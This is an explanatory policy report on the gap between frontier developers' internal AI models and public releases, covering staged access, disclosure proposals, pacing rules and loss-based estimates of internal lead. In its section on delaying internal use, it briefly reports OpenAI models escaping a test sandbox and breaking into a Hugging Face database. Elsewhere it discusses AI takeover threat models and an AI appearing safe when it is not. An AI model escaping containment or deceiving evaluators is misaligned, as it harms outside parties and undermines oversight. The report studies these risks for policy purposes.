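# How prepared institutions are for AI capabilities that developers know of before public release

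## How an AI model moves from training to public release, and who sees it when

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, use their new models before anyone else does. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how their staff work with a new model for weeks or months, testing and revising it, before a wider group gets access, if one ever does. This creates an internal-public gap, which is the difference, in capability or in months, between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

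That gap matters to any institution that has to adjust to a new capability. A bank needs to fix its software before criminals can use AI to break into it, and a university needs to change its examinations before students can have AI write their essays. Whether these institutions are ready, and whether hearing from developers earlier would help, depends on what they are told at each step between training and release.

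### From pretraining to internal use

Development starts with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Engineers track progress by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Pretraining is slow because it requires so much calculation, and it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the training team can use the model at this point, and its uses are limited because it continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Outsiders may not know the training run exists. Developers have a reason to keep it secret, since advance knowledge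 of a run is valuable to competitors (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

Later training, or post-training, turns this raw predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers show the model worked examples, have people rate its answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power on each answer, and less from size alone. A model's capabilities can therefore change late in development, which matters to anyone tracking them from outside. Two copies of the same model saved a month apart (called checkpoints) may differ in what they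 can do, and a single copy's abilities may vary with how much computing power it is given.

Employees start working with a checkpoint once it is useful. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Others define it more broadly. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, even if customers can also use it, and Delaney and colleagues include public models that staff run with weaker safety filters. Stix and colleagues' narrower definition is more useful for questions of timing because it covers only use inside the company before, or without, any outside access. Employees often use these models to build further AI. For instance, OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for later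 versions of Codex.

Hundreds or thousands of employees may know what an internally deployed model can do while no public official does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models are never released and are only used inside the company.

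America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* gives three engineering reasons why companies don't release a model as soon as it works: staff must train it to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run for millions of people, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. The institute is a think tank that argues for more government access to unreleased models, but OpenAI's own account of o3, below, supports this list. Companies also have a commercial reason to wait. Delaney and colleagues expect them to grow more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because rivals would buy them.

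### Testers, partners and the public

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release. The testers may come from a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a private evaluator, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Testing takes time because testers have to set up long tasks, run them repeatedly and interpret odd results, and because the developer may need to fix what they find. It is also optional in most places. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. OpenAI named five outside testers, with the longest continuous access lasting more than two weeks, and said that findings from the pre-release period are covered by confidentiality agreements or need its approval before publication.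 The outsiders who know most about the model therefore cannot freely warn others. A closer arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who has ongoing access inside the developer, similar to an employee's.

Restricted access, if it happens, comes next. Selected organisations can now use the model for their own purposes, but the public cannot. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a group of security partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Everyone else may know of a model only from its announcement, or not at all. This stage is meant to give the chosen organisations time, and the developer also needs time to vet them and work out safeguards for a larger audience. Restricted and public access can also run side by side. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5.1,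 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Public release is the point at which anyone can use the model, though paying customers often get access first. In a staged release, the developer deliberately widens access in steps or releases weaker versions before stronger ones. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own computers, so they can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run it, and the developer cannot recall it.

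### The example of o3

OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model that works through long intermediate steps before it answers, passed through most of these stages partly in public view. The company previewed it on 20 December 2024, and chief executive Sam Altman called it the start of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). In his notes on the livestream, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a score of 96.7% on a hard mathematics competition, against 83.3% for the previous model, o1. Nobody in the audience could try o3, but safety researchers could apply until 10 January for early access to OpenAI's coming models, under *Early Access Terms* (OpenAI, 2024) that allowed only safety research. Altman expected the smaller o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new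 frontier models o3 and o3 mini*.

OpenAI released the smaller model on time, but o3 was late. For a while, OpenAI planned to fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports that Altman reversed this plan in April 2025, explaining that combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected and that OpenAI needed enough computing capacity for the demand it foresaw. Some customers were already using o3 through another product. In February, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, for Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) identifies the underlying model as an early version of o3.

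Outside testers worked on early checkpoints and the final candidates. METR's evaluation took 15 days, and the American and British government institutes ran their own tests, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 117 days after the preview. Subscribers to three paid plans got it that day, and business and university accounts got it a week later. Free users could try only o4-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported in its release post (2025) that it had completely rebuilt its safety training data, adding requests about biological threats and malicious software that the models should refuse. Safeguards, product planning and computing capacity all took up some of the four months, but it is unclear how much time each took.

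The o3 model released in April was also different from the one previewed in December, so an institution that planned around the preview's scores would have prepared for a product that was never released in that form. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested the preview for the December announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 75.7% for a run within its cost limit and 87.5% for a run with 172 times as much computing. When ARC Prize tested the April version, it scored 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, with less computing available per answer, tuning for chat and products, and the ability to read images. OpenAI had also trained the preview on puzzles from the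 benchmark's public set, so some of the drop may be unrelated to general ability. Altman maintained that o3 had improved a good deal since December.

OpenAI chose to announce o3 early, which gave people outside the company more notice than they might otherwise have had. The 117 days between announcement and release don't include the time the model was used internally before the announcement.

### Notice, evidence and use

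Outsiders can get three separate things before a model is released. The first is notice that a capability exists. The second is evidence for judging that claim, such as test results, methods and examples of failure. The third is use of the model. Capability disclosure means telling outsiders what a model can do. It covers notice and evidence but need not include use.

A bank that hears a new model can find software flaws has reason to repair its software sooner. If it also sees which kinds of software the model breaks, it knows which systems to repair first. To search its own code for the flaws the model would find, it needs access to the model or a partner who has access.

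Notice of o3, evidence about it and access to it reached different people at different times. The public knew about the model from December, but the expected release date was wrong by more than two months. The public evidence was a set of charts from OpenAI and one independent benchmark result. Deep research subscribers could use an early version for a narrow task. METR had access to the model and to evidence about it for 15 days, but OpenAI controlled what METR could publish. A model can also be well known while it remains unavailable. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, cites the OpenAI system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the company did not plan to release for months.

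Proposals for reform differ in whether they would provide notice of new capabilities, evidence about them, or use of the models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to provide notice and evidence by publishing summaries of how internal models differ from public ones, including any sudden advance in areas such as hacking, and by giving regulators the sensitive details. The America First Policy Institute's first two options would let government agencies use the models themselves. Its third would give agencies only a monthly report, and the institute concedes that this option favours awareness over access and the repair of defences.

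### What developers themselves do not know

All of this assumes that the developer knows what it has built, but often it finds out only afterwards. Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but particular skills can appear abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed five sizes of a small research model, each trained ten times from different random starting points, and found that some abilities arrived suddenly and at unpredictable moments in training. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, so the result is better evidence of how sudden gains can happen than of how large the problem is at the frontier.

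Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that a test giving no credit for nearly correct answers will show a leap where a finer measure shows steady progress. If they are right, a developer tracking the finer measure could see a capability coming. But much of what institutions worry about is all-or-nothing, like the stricter test. For example, a break-in harms a bank only if it works.

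When internal deployment begins, developers have only a partial estimate of what a model can do, which they revise as they and their testers learn more. One reason is that training for one purpose also produces skill at another. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, but the model became able to attack software through training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Test results also depend on how the model is set up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, the tools and prompting around a model changed its measured capability far more than moving from one version to the next. A weak score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet set the model up properly. Strong results can mislead too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that those obtained before release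 often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Even a developer that shares everything it knows can therefore give outsiders only a partial estimate.

### What it means to be prepared

Four things can be checked when an institution says it is "prepared", a vague word that is easy to claim. The people responsible should know of the capability and be able to state what it means for them, and a plan should name who will do what. The institution should also have the staff and tools to carry out the plan, and should complete the work, such as repairing software or changing an examination, before others have the capability.

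An institution's head start is the period between when it first learns of a capability and when others can use that capability against it or around it. Its adaptation time is how long it needs to understand the capability, decide what to do and put the change into effect. The institution adapts in time only if its adaptation time is no longer than its head start. A university that heard of o3 on the day of the preview and needed six months to approve new examination rules would have been about two months late. The head start may end before the developer's own release date if a rival or an open-weight model offers the same capability first.

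The available evidence on awareness, plans, staffing and completed action is uneven. Disclosure documents show what an institution could have known, but not whether anyone there read them. Surveys cover awareness, plans and staffing, but rely mostly on respondents' own accounts. Exercises can test a plan and the people responsible for it, but only in an invented scenario. Assessing completed action requires dated records from real releases and early-access programmes, such as records of when a flaw was discovered and when a fix was installed. Even these seldom show what the institution would have done without the warning.

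## Why earlier notice might help institutions, and why it might not

Early notice might help because institutions change slowly and AI models improve quickly. If a hospital needs four months to replace vulnerable software, it should hear about a model that can break into that software four months before criminals have it. But notice can have no effect. Developers usually gain time by withholding a model from the public while their own staff keep using it, which may leave most people less prepared than they would otherwise have been.

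### How a warning becomes a change

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Companies and governments can change the AI itself, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests, or limit who gets it. They can also adapt, which means taking a capability and its spread as given and changing other things so that it does less damage. Similarly, countries can respond to climate change by cutting emissions or building flood defences.

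Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. Training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files make the attack less likely to succeed. The company can also limit the damage, for example by keeping false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal. It needs to know that such attacks are coming, but it doesn't need access to the model to take any of these steps.

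Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. An institution's adaptation time is how long it takes to complete these steps. Early notice mainly helps with the first step, because it lets people work out sooner and more accurately how a capability could hurt them. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widespread.

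Institutions can fail to act on a risk however early they are warned. Britain, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known risks go unaddressed: the people who understand the risk may not be the ones who have to act, institutions may lack the money, skills or ways to act together, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. Extra time makes these problems easier to work on but doesn't solve them.

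Developers could give notice even before a model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies disclose when a large training run will start and end, how much computing power it will use and what they expect the model to be able to do. A government that knew a powerful model was due in the autumn could prepare its cybersecurity agency and police, and help schools and retraining services get ready. Outside testers could make sure they have staff available when training ends.

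Belfield expects the paperwork to be a small burden, since companies already hold the information. The commercial objection is more serious, because a rival that knows a release date can try to release first. Disclosing some security details would also help attackers. Belfield proposes weighing each item separately and giving trusted governments what is too sensitive to publish. But Belfield also wants schools, universities and job centres to prepare, and they would learn nothing from a confidential report unless a government passed the warning on.

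### The time before a capability spreads

Preparation is easiest while few people have the capability, and that period may be short. Bernardi and colleagues rely here on Pilz, Heim and Brown, who observed in 2023 that for a decade, better hardware and training methods had been lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The developers with the most computing power reach a capability first, and others follow as it becomes affordable. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that.

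Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time between learning what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and those groups being able to do it. She offers the idea as an alternative to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She objects that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Even real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary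 Government Intervention?* points out, and they work as well as they do because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

Toner would use the buffer for large projects, such as teaching infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks, building the newest capabilities into defensive software and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. She presents these as sketches, not expert recommendations. The buffer can be lengthened if developers delay a capability's wide availability or researchers forecast the capability sooner. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

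Her buffer is the time that society as a whole has, and an individual institution may get much less of it. If a developer has known about a capability for five months when a hospital hears of it, and criminals can use it a month later, the hospital has one month to prepare. The best theoretical argument for disclosure is that it gives institutions more of that time without requiring anyone to delay a release.

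Toner doesn't promise that the time will be enough. She doubts society would cope well if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Even without such a discovery, the buffer can be short, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best public ones by only about four months.

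Differential access is meant to help defenders do more with short notice by giving them the capability itself as well as a warning. In a 2025 proposal for cybersecurity, developers would choose among three levels of openness. They would promote low-risk tools to everyone, give vetted users controlled access to riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful of defenders. The choice would depend on how much harm the model could do, how securely a given defender could handle it, and how many other people that defender protects. A company that maintains widely used software would get access before a small business, because one repair to that software protects every customer.

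Many of the organisations most at risk, such as schools and hospitals, don't have the staff to use an advanced hacking model even if a developer offers them one. The model's owner or a government could instead run test attacks and tell each organisation what it found. Strict limits on access also keep out independent researchers who would have found and fixed flaws, while attackers turn to open-weight or stolen models. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier objects to one company deciding whose systems get protection. He argues that such a company will miss things, and that the people who depend on the hospital or power grid it missed never had a say.

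### A simple model of notice

An institution is ready if its head start, *H*, is at least as long as its adaptation time, *A*, both in days.

Institutions differ in how fast they adapt, so a given period of notice will be enough for some and not for others. As an invented example, suppose that half of all institutions can adapt within 90 days, half of the rest within the next 90 days, and so on. The share that is ready after *H* days' notice is then 1 − 2^(−*H*/90), which is 37% after 60 days and 60% after 120 days.

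Now suppose nobody acts for the first 30 days, perhaps because the warning has to wait for a board meeting. The share becomes 1 − 2^(−(*H* − 30)/90), or zero if the notice is 30 days or less. Sixty days of notice now covers 21%, and 120 days covers 50%.

| Days of notice | Ready if work starts at once | Ready if work starts after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 0% |
| 60 | 37% | 21% |
| 90 | 50% | 37% |
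| 120 | 60% | 50% |
| 180 | 75% | 69% |

The month of inaction does the most harm when notice is short. It removes more than two-fifths of the benefit of 60 days' notice, but only about a sixth of the benefit of 120 days' notice. It is also very hard to give the slowest organisations enough notice. Getting 90% of organisations ready would take about 300 days even if they all started immediately, which is far longer than a developer is likely to hold a model back.

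Helping institutions adapt faster can work as well as warning them sooner. If half of organisations could adapt within 45 days instead of 90, then 60 days' notice would be enough for 60% of all organisations, provided they started immediately. Doubling the notice to 120 days without speeding up adaptation would have the same effect. A government that cannot persuade developers to disclose more could still shorten adaptation time by paying for staff or simplifying approvals.

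Earlier notice is usually less reliable, which matters for proposals like Belfield's. Suppose a forecast comes 120 days ahead but may name the wrong capability, and organisations gain nothing from preparing for the wrong one. If nobody corrects the mistake in time, the forecast has to be right at least 61% of the time to do better than notice that comes 60 days ahead and is certain to be right. This again assumes that work starts at once. In practice, a developer could send a vague early warning and a precise one later, but institutions that have prepared for several capabilities that never appeared may stop paying attention.

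The example wrongly treats all organisations as equally important and independent of each other. A bank that has finished its own repairs can still suffer a break-in through a supplier that has not finished its repairs. The curve also shows every organisation adapting eventually, but some never will.

### The case against holding back release

When a developer gives institutions more time to prepare by delaying a model's public release, its own staff usually keep using the model, often to build the next one. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a note about such delays in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against them unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

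The argument for earlier notice rests on the fear that AI could take power from people, either for its own goals or on behalf of a small group. A developer uses one model internally to help build a stronger one, then releases the stronger model and uses it to build the next. Even if a takeover happened only after a public release, the released model's goals would already depend on the earlier model that did the research, so a safety test just before release would come too late.

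Delay also has drawbacks for everyone else. The gap between internal and public models grows, and people judge AI by models that are months out of date. Fewer outsiders can study the newest systems or use them for safety research, and more of the power that AI brings stays with a few companies. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, only one company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which is part of why nobody acts effectively. A story isn't evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a school board that can use only last year's model has little reason to plan for what newer models can do.

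The note's author thinks that giving selected partners access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, keeps few of the benefits of full release. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and the public still could not use it four months later. The note does not measure the harms or benefits of that delay, so this is a judgement about one case.

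Some people who worry less about takeover share the concern about power. In June 2026 the White House put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. Commenters on *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much secrecy was likely. One expected the American government to insist on privileged access to, and some control over, any model far ahead of those available to the public. That would check the company's power, but schools and hospitals would know no more than before.

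*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delaying the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. The author considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful beyond that. The best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, the author adds, might be to keep a wide gap between internal and public models so that defenders have the largest possible advantage. This would take discipline and cost a great deal of money, and it could backfire if the public models later improved in one large jump.

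The note favours public release unless one cares mainly about human misuse over weeks or months. For many institutions this concession matters more than the rest of the argument, because such misuse is what a bank cares about while it repairs its software. The author also thinks that attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but that biological misuse is easier to block, because a model can refuse dangerous questions without getting in defenders' way. A model that refused to look for software flaws would be useless to the people trying to fix them.

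Another argument against public release is that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or train cheaper models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and leaves everyone less time to prepare. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author accepts this as a reason for delay if people who hold it are open about it, at least with themselves.

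A developer could also choose never to release its most dangerous models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between AI's power and human control. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders were debating whether to keep future models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The AI Futures note reaches a similar conclusion, because competitors would press for release, thieves might take the model, and a sufficiently capable AI might appear safe when it was not.

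### Gradual public release as preparation

Some people think institutions prepare best when developers release each new model to the public, in small steps. Users find out what a model can do, including things its developer missed, and far more defenders can work on the problems. Institutions can also use each release to anticipate the next. A teacher who sees a model write a passable essay this year can expect a good one soon, and can show the passable one to a head teacher who doubts it.

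In the model above, public release without earlier notice gives institutions no head start on the capability released that day. Students and teachers get the essay writer at the same time. Institutions benefit when the next version comes out, because they already understand the technology and can adapt faster, and because the weak version gave them advance notice of the strong one. In the invented example, if the weak version comes out 120 days before the strong one and institutions act on it at once, coverage reaches 60% without any private briefings.

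Learning from gradual release works only when the steps are small and the harm from each is tolerable. A university can survive a term of dishonest essays and change its exams afterwards, but nobody should learn about biological weapons this way. Some abilities may also appear too suddenly for a weaker public version to give any warning. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, but mainly to slow the spread of a capability while society prepares. AI Futures recommends quick steps, so that the public is never far behind. Both policies can be called gradual release, but a developer following the first would hold back some models that it would publish under the second.

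### Delaying internal use as well

If the problem is that staff use a model while the public waits, the developer could make its staff wait too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the plan would make a frontier developer wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and the developer could still use the model for safety work.

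Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). It also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls these steps experiments and has said the 14-day wait could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

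The wait would help institutions mainly by postponing the next model and any new capabilities it brings. No one would learn about the current model from the wait, and the developer could release that model to the public in the meantime. On the generous assumption that an agency warned organisations on the first day and the whole wait counted towards their head start, 60 to 90 days would be enough for 37% to 50% of organisations in the invented example, or 21% to 37% if they took a month to begin. Anthropic's 14 days would be enough for 10%, or for none if they took a month to begin.

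Other parts of Amodei's plan could provide the missing notice. Developers would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, not only when they released it. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but worries that a company could write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* recommends that the American government expand its evaluations to learn more about internal models. That would inform officials earlier without slowing anyone down, though a bank or school would benefit only if officials shared what they learned.

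The AI Futures note goes further than Amodei for models that can do most or all of AI research by themselves, suggesting that developers release them to the public before using them for that research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for this. Anthropic's current policy may not, because, according to Parekh, the company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If that pause lasts more than 14 days after training, a new model could help build its successor before the public can use it, which the AI Futures note warns about.

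Competition limits how long one company can wait. Amodei notes that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. A law would stop American rivals from overtaking a company that waited, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Waiting two or three months with every new generation could quickly use up the American lead, which is why Amodei wants export controls on chips and cooperation with China. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), it wants to put off superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

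Outsiders also need to know that a wait has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Embedded assessors could check the dates and look at what staff were doing with the model, which would answer much of this criticism if they were free to publish their findings. Doubts about motive are harder to settle. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's earlier call for a global mechanism to slow AI was genuine.

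Even a strictly enforced wait would leave some internal risks, because safety work would continue. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability when this happened. Amodei's rule would probably allow that kind of test, and Hugging Face had no head start. Theft is also a risk as soon as training ends. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that someone could steal a trained model even if nobody is using it. Postponing the training run, as Anthropic has done, delays that risk, but a wait that begins after training does not.

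## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

In late 2026, the best internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic were probably two to five months ahead of the models those companies sold. The range is wide because developers publish little about unreleased models, and because a lead can be measured in days, by how well the models predict text, or by their test scores. Which of two models is better sometimes depends on the measure.

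### Counting the days

The most direct way to measure this gap is to count the days between when staff began using a model and when the public could. Developers rarely publish when internal use began. The 117 days between o3's announcement and release, for example, do not include its earlier use inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which had the same pretraining loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in December. The public therefore waited about four months for an equally well-pretrained model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Because the delay was deliberate, four months may be longer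 than Anthropic's usual gap.

Some models have no release date, so the full gap between training and release cannot be measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined in the autumn of 2026 under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had existed for at least three months. One of the three may have been Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days later. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic had not released. An average over released models leaves out cases like this one, so it understates the typical gap.

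The number of days a company holds back a model also doesn't measure how much better it is than the public one. A model held back for four months might barely improve on the public model, while one held back for four weeks might be able to do something entirely new.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models going back to GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Outsiders had rarely seen such figures, because competitors can use them to judge how advanced a company's models are.

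To calculate it, engineers run the model on unseen text and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that really came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity *L* is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761 on token prediction and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, 凤凰网 reports. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the public model gave the correct token a probability of about 47% on average (the geometric mean) and the unreleased one about 48%.

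A difference of one percentage point may matter, because small changes in this number have accompanied large changes in what OpenAI's models can do. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and according to Pachocki, the groundbreaking results began once the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

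Converting the gap of 0.029 into months requires an estimate of how fast the loss has been falling. GPT-5.6 probably stood near 0.82, though the evidence is indirect. According to Zvi, Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 model at 0.819 on OpenAI's test text and said this put it in the same range as GPT-5.6. From 0.82 to GPT-6.2's 0.761 is a fall of 0.059, about twice the gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. At that rate, the unreleased model was ahead by about half the time that separated GPT-5.6 from GPT-6.2. That time cannot have been much more than six months, because OpenAI released the model before GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, on 23 April. If it was four months, the unreleased model was about two months ahead.

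The dates are firmer if the calculation starts from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. Zvi points out that its pretraining score was little different from GPT-4's, so about 0.91. The loss then fell by about 0.149 in the eleven months to November 2026, or 0.0135 a month. At that pace, a fall of 0.029 takes a little over two months.

Both calculations use the pace of 2026, which was exceptionally fast. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and GPT-5.2's release three years later, the loss fell by only about 0.08. At that earlier pace, OpenAI would have needed about 13 months to close the gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. Two months at the 2026 pace therefore represents a much larger difference between models than two months did in 2024.

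The estimate has several weaknesses. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the loss is measured. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models and therefore the 13-month figure.

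OpenAI adds that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, each reduction in loss will be smaller but will represent more progress. A straight-line conversion like the one above would then make the lead look shorter than it is.

Engineers can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, when a model may still need months of further training to be much use. Part of any lead in loss is therefore the time normally needed to finish a model, so staff at a company with a better base model may not have a better assistant yet.

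### Why lower loss does not always mean a better model

Two weeks after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and argued against relying on loss to limit AI development. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on values of loss they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

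To show this, Kaplan compared loss with scores on the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The index combines results from many tests into one number, where higher is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 凤凰网 give the same figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
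| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost identical in loss but span 22 points on the index. Reinforcement learning had given o1 and o3 reasoning abilities that GPT-4o lacked. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but lacked that training, and it scored 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

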